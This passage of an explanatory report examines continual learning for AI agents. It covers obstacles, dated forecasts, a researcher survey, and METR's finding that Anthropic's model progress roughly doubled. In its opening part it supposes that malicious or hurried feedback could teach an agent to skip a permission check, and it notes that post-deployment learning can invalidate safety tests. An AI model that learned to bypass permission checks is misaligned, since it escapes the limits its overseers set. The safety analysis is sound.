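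Feedback can also be wrong or malicious. Transformer notes that if a model updated whenever a user praised or criticized it, people could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users might eventually make it forget its original training. The damage could be less obvious in a software company, where an engineer in a hurry might approve twenty changes that skip a permission check, teaching the agent that skipping it is acceptable. A bad habit in the weights is harder to find and remove than a bad rule in an instruction file, so it may go unnoticed until it causes an incident.

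Base models also change every few months. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 5.5 by September 2026, with at least three versions in between. An adapter is a set of changes to one model's weights, so it doesn't fit a new model with different weights. The company would have to keep its records, train each new version on them, and check that the lessons had carried over. Notes have a clear advantage here, as GEPA's prompts improved a model they weren't written for. Repeating the training may cost little, but a company that waits six months for continual learning to help could find that a newer model without that training is already better.

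Finally, test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that once a model keeps learning after deployment, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." Ordinary reliability suffers too. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says people trust static weights because what worked yesterday should work today, while a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users.

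Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every new version that a model makes of itself, after an evaluation of its safety and skill. A company that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 customers every week would need 52,000 approvals a year. Automatic tests could handle most of them and restore a customer's previous version when a score dropped, but they would catch only the kinds of damage that someone had thought to test for.

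## When each obstacle might be overcome

Published forecasts for continual learning run from 2026 to the mid-2030s, partly because forecasters define solving it differently. The least demanding standard is a working prototype, a stricter one is an agent that many companies use, and the strictest is an agent that learns a job as quickly as a human employee. One AI safety researcher, for example, put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years at 40%, but would have said 65% for working prototypes, even if cost, reliability or security problems kept them out of wide use.

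Forecasters also disagree about whether an agent that writes notes for itself, such as skill files, counts as a continual learner. If it does, continual learning is already on sale, and the only question is how well it works. The leading companies' coding agents don't qualify under a stricter definition that requires the model's weights to change.

### Dated forecasts and how they have fared

| Made | Forecaster | When | What would count |
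|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Dwarkesh Patel | 50% by 2032 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| June 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario | 50% by the end of 2028 | The same |
| July 2025 | Dario Amodei | No date, but perhaps easier than it seems | Not defined |
| August 2025 | Nathan Lambert | Starts to "appear magical" within 18 months | Models pick up subtle context from the information they receive |
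| October 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | About a decade | Agents overcome this and several other weaknesses |
| December 2025 | Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | Probably 2026 | Solved "in a satisfying way" |
| February 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Clear within the year | Skill files and context are good enough |

Patel and Kokotajlo used the same definition, so their forecasts are the easiest to compare. Karpathy's estimate of a decade also includes the time needed to fix agents' limited intelligence and poor computer use, so he may expect continual learning to arrive sooner.

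Douglas's forecast for the end of 2026 looks too optimistic on most readings, though "satisfying" is vague enough that Douglas could still claim partial success. Agents carry lessons from one job to the next, and the best of them learned the hidden rules of new games about as well as talented students. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, with little of it in coding, and Google has tested its sleep framework only on small models.

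Mowshowitz's forecast has held up better. Skill files and context have become the usual way for agents to keep what they learn. It isn't yet clear that they are good enough, since even the right summary of an earlier bug fix helped agents solve only 1 to 5 percentage points more issues. If "within the year" meant twelve months, the forecast period ends in February 2027.

Lambert's forecast period ends at about the same time, and the forecast is worded too loosely to be proved wrong. In February 2026, Dean Ball described Claude Opus 4.6 looking through old projects on his computer. For example, it would find that a dataset had needed an extra processing step two months earlier and account for that in its new plan. This is roughly what Lambert predicted, but it falls far short of Patel's standard.

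A company might also have solved the problem in secret, as a rumour on social media claimed in early 2026. A sceptical forum user replied that a company with a full solution could charge more than $10,000 a month for a remote worker, so it would be under great pressure to release it. This is a good argument against a secret full solution but a weaker one against a partial solution. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it hadn't released by early November.

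Video games are a further test, because an agent playing an unfamiliar game has to experiment and improve over many hours. In January 2026, one forecaster estimated an 80% chance that an agent with a generic harness would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over months, and Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours.

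The forecaster gave a 20% chance that an agent would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at *Slay the Spire 2*. By August, agents with a harness built for that game had won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder one. Across games, mathematics, video and planning, the forecaster judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

### A survey of safety researchers

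A 2026 survey of AI safety researchers covered agents that update persistently during deployment, learn new capabilities efficiently and don't forget old ones. Ten people replied, one of whom didn't want their answers published. They could skip questions.

Five of the seven respondents who gave a forecast put the chance of agents of this kind being widespread within three years below 50%, and three put it below 30%. One respondent expected them to take 10 to 15 years. However, four of six thought the first transformative AI systems would more likely than not be continual learners, and three put the chance above 70%. The survey defined transformative AI systems as able to do the work of most full-time jobs, or of jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages.

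Seven answers are far too few to establish what researchers in general expect. Even with a random sample of seven, which this wasn't, the true share of sceptics could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%. The disagreement within the group is more informative. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart, and two respondents objected that the definition seemed to exclude agents that learn by writing skill files.

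### Signs of progress to watch for

Another approach is to say in advance what progress would look like. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, sets out eight indicators and assesses the evidence as of September 2025. It concludes that more compute had driven much of the progress so far, and that it was uncertain how much future progress would need new research ideas instead.

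AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, treats learning on the job as part of adaptability. It says this could improve through longer or better-used context windows, or through quick ways to adapt a model's weights. For the second route, it suggests watching whether methods such as SEAL, which trains a model to write its own training data, move from research into products.

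By that standard, progress has been uneven. Models now recall details from nearly a million tokens far better than they did in 2025, but the continual learning methods that followed SEAL are still research projects. AISI suggests watching for AI wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes, as a sign of progress on work that is hard to grade. METR's recent tests of such work are discouraging, since its staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

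The institute mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for AI that can do most mental work, but some of them thought such AI would be impossible without continual learning. The report also extrapolated METR's time horizons and projected that AI would be able to do month-long tasks by 2030. It assumed that time horizons would double every seven months, which is slower than most of the data since 2024 suggest.

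### What an 8% yearly chance adds up to

Forecasters can't know when a breakthrough will come, but they can base a forecast on a guess at its yearly probability. One forum participant guessed there was about an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, after some scaling and adjustment. Several kinds of advance would count, including continual learning and models that reason in internal numbers instead of text.

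If the chance is the same every year, the probability of at least one breakthrough in n years is

P = 1 − 0.92ⁿ

That gives a 34% probability after five years and 50% after about 8.3 years. Another participant thought developers couldn't change a model's architecture that quickly and put the chance closer to 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027, which would give 1.5% after five years. The formula is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the guessed annual probability.

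Faster research has the same effect as more time. If researchers work at s times the old speed, n calendar years contain sn years of research, so

P = 1 − 0.92^(sn)

| Speed of research | Five-year chance at 8% a year | Five-year chance at 0.3% a year | Years to even odds at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 34% | 1.5% | 8.3 |
| 1.4x | 44% | 2.1% | 5.9 |
| 2x | 57% | 3.0% | 4.2 |
| 3x | 71% | 4.4% | 2.8 |

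Research might also keep accelerating. If its speed doubled every year, from 1x in the first year to 16x in the fifth, five years would produce as much research as 31 years at the first year's speed. The chance would then be 92% under the optimistic guess and 9% under the pessimistic one.

Kokotajlo says he disagrees with Patel because he expects algorithmic progress to accelerate once AI systems code better than the best people, so an advance that seems likely in 2032 would come in 2028. If Patel's median is the middle of 2032, about 6.7 years of research remained in October 2025. To finish by the end of 2028, researchers would have to average about 2.1 times the old speed. Patel may already have allowed for some acceleration, in which case they would have to go even faster.

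### METR's study of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much AI was speeding up AI research. Earlier that year, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. Algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

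In July, METR (2026) warned that AI's contribution is hard to separate from the contributions of people and compute. Developers also tend to report their successes, and faster progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much better evidence, because METR could examine the company's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index and compared growth since October 2025 with earlier growth.

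METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores depends on how one analyses them:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR's alternative choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
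| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Toby Ord, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos | 1.4x |

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's two possible explanations for getting a lower figure when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks. Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump rather than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. Both points are reasonable and make the public case for a doubling weaker than it appears from METR's main estimate.

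Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that benchmark scores aren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR confirms that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain. METR's staff also disagreed somewhat among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

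Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In his full response in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says the exact size of the speed-up is hard to determine.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

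METR is confident that Anthropic didn't accelerate by scaling up training compute faster than before, though compute still grew. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first accelerated in late 2025.

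Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. METR collected these figures from interviews and informal polls, and people often misjudge such things. But a twelvefold gain is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed is

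1 / (1 − f + f/12)

This equals 2 when f is about 55%. If f stayed there, the overall speed could never exceed about 2.2 times its original level, however fast the agents became. Going beyond that would require them to take over more of the work.

AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training by itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The gains from AI come mostly from people using it as an assistant, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

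In a July experiment, METR found a similar limit in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the experiment builds on a pattern in METR's earlier tests, in which agents often beat people at simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow.

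METR found no convincing evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit Anthropic in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's caveat that its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study. The study lasted only 11 weeks and didn't cover the most sensitive topics, so it could easily have missed a bottleneck.

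Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as AI compressing two years of progress into one. In August, the company reported that it was below this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past it. Anthropic then told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition, as Mowshowitz reported. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

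The study changed some forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who in June 2025 expected AI to transform the world around 2032, said he had been seriously wrong about how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Because of the study, he now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

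### Whether faster research will reach continual learning

METR's twofold speed-up is almost exactly what it would take for Kokotajlo's date to be right. But METR measured how fast one company's models improve on well-specified tasks, and the search for a new way of learning may not speed up by the same factor.

AI assistance should help early in that search because it lets researchers try far more ideas. According to 80,000 Hours, one Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Many of the methods for updating weights started as small-model experiments, which an agent can set up and run cheaply.

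The later part is harder to accelerate. Full-sized tests still take scarce compute, and it is hard to tell whether a method has succeeded. An agent can complete a hundred short assignments in a few days, but a company may need months to find out whether the agent's designs hold up and whether it learned from the ones that didn't. A faster research team can't make customers' deployments and failures happen sooner.

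AI that speeds up research could still lead to continual learning indirectly. Anthropic's agents already help with research even though their weights don't change between jobs, and Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best people's sample efficiency. Automated researchers could then work on improving sample efficiency. This won't work if good research depends on judgement that people build up over months, because continual learning would then have to come first. The agents' weak contributions to the most important stages of training are consistent with this, but they could equally reflect ordinary limits that the next few models will overcome.

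### How progress on one obstacle affects the others

Better use of context reduces the need to change a model's weights, so developers don't need to overcome every obstacle separately. At five bug fixes a day, full records of the work fill a million-token window in eight working days, but a 50-million-token window would last about 390 working days, or roughly a year and a half. If the model could use the whole window reliably and cheaply, a company could keep the full record of every job and let each new model read it. Weight updates would then matter mainly for judgement that a model can't get from reading the record.

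A model that makes better use of its context would also produce better weight updates, because it is a better teacher in self-distillation. Samuel Hammond expects a system that turns what the model has cached during a session into a small change to the weights. The next session would start with an empty cache, and tests would check that the updated model still behaved like the old one with its full context.

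Higher sample efficiency would make updates cheaper and, more importantly, possible with the experience a company has. An agent that deploys software five times a week would take almost four years to learn a habit if it needed 1,000 deployments, but only a month if it needed 20. With 20, it could learn from real work, whereas with 1,000, somebody would have to build a simulated deployment system. An agent that needs fewer updates is also less likely to overwrite earlier skills.

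Low sample efficiency also slows progress on context, because developers use RL to teach models to work over long contexts. A method that lets models learn more from each attempt would improve both kinds of learning.

More compute can partly make up for poor sample efficiency. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3e23 FLOP in a lifetime, while the largest training runs are reaching 1e27, more than 3,000 times as much. If an algorithm learned as efficiently as the best people and needed no more compute than a brain, developers could build vastly superhuman systems with the data centers they already have.

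These connections make it misleading to estimate separately when each obstacle will be overcome and then multiply the probabilities. Suppose reliable 50-million-token contexts and practical weight updates each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance is 25% for an agent that needs both and 75% for an agent that needs only one of them. If one underlying advance would bring both, the chance is 50% whether the agent needs both or only one.

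Either route is probably enough for an agent to learn facts about a company. Judging which designs will last may require both, so agents will probably gain that ability later.
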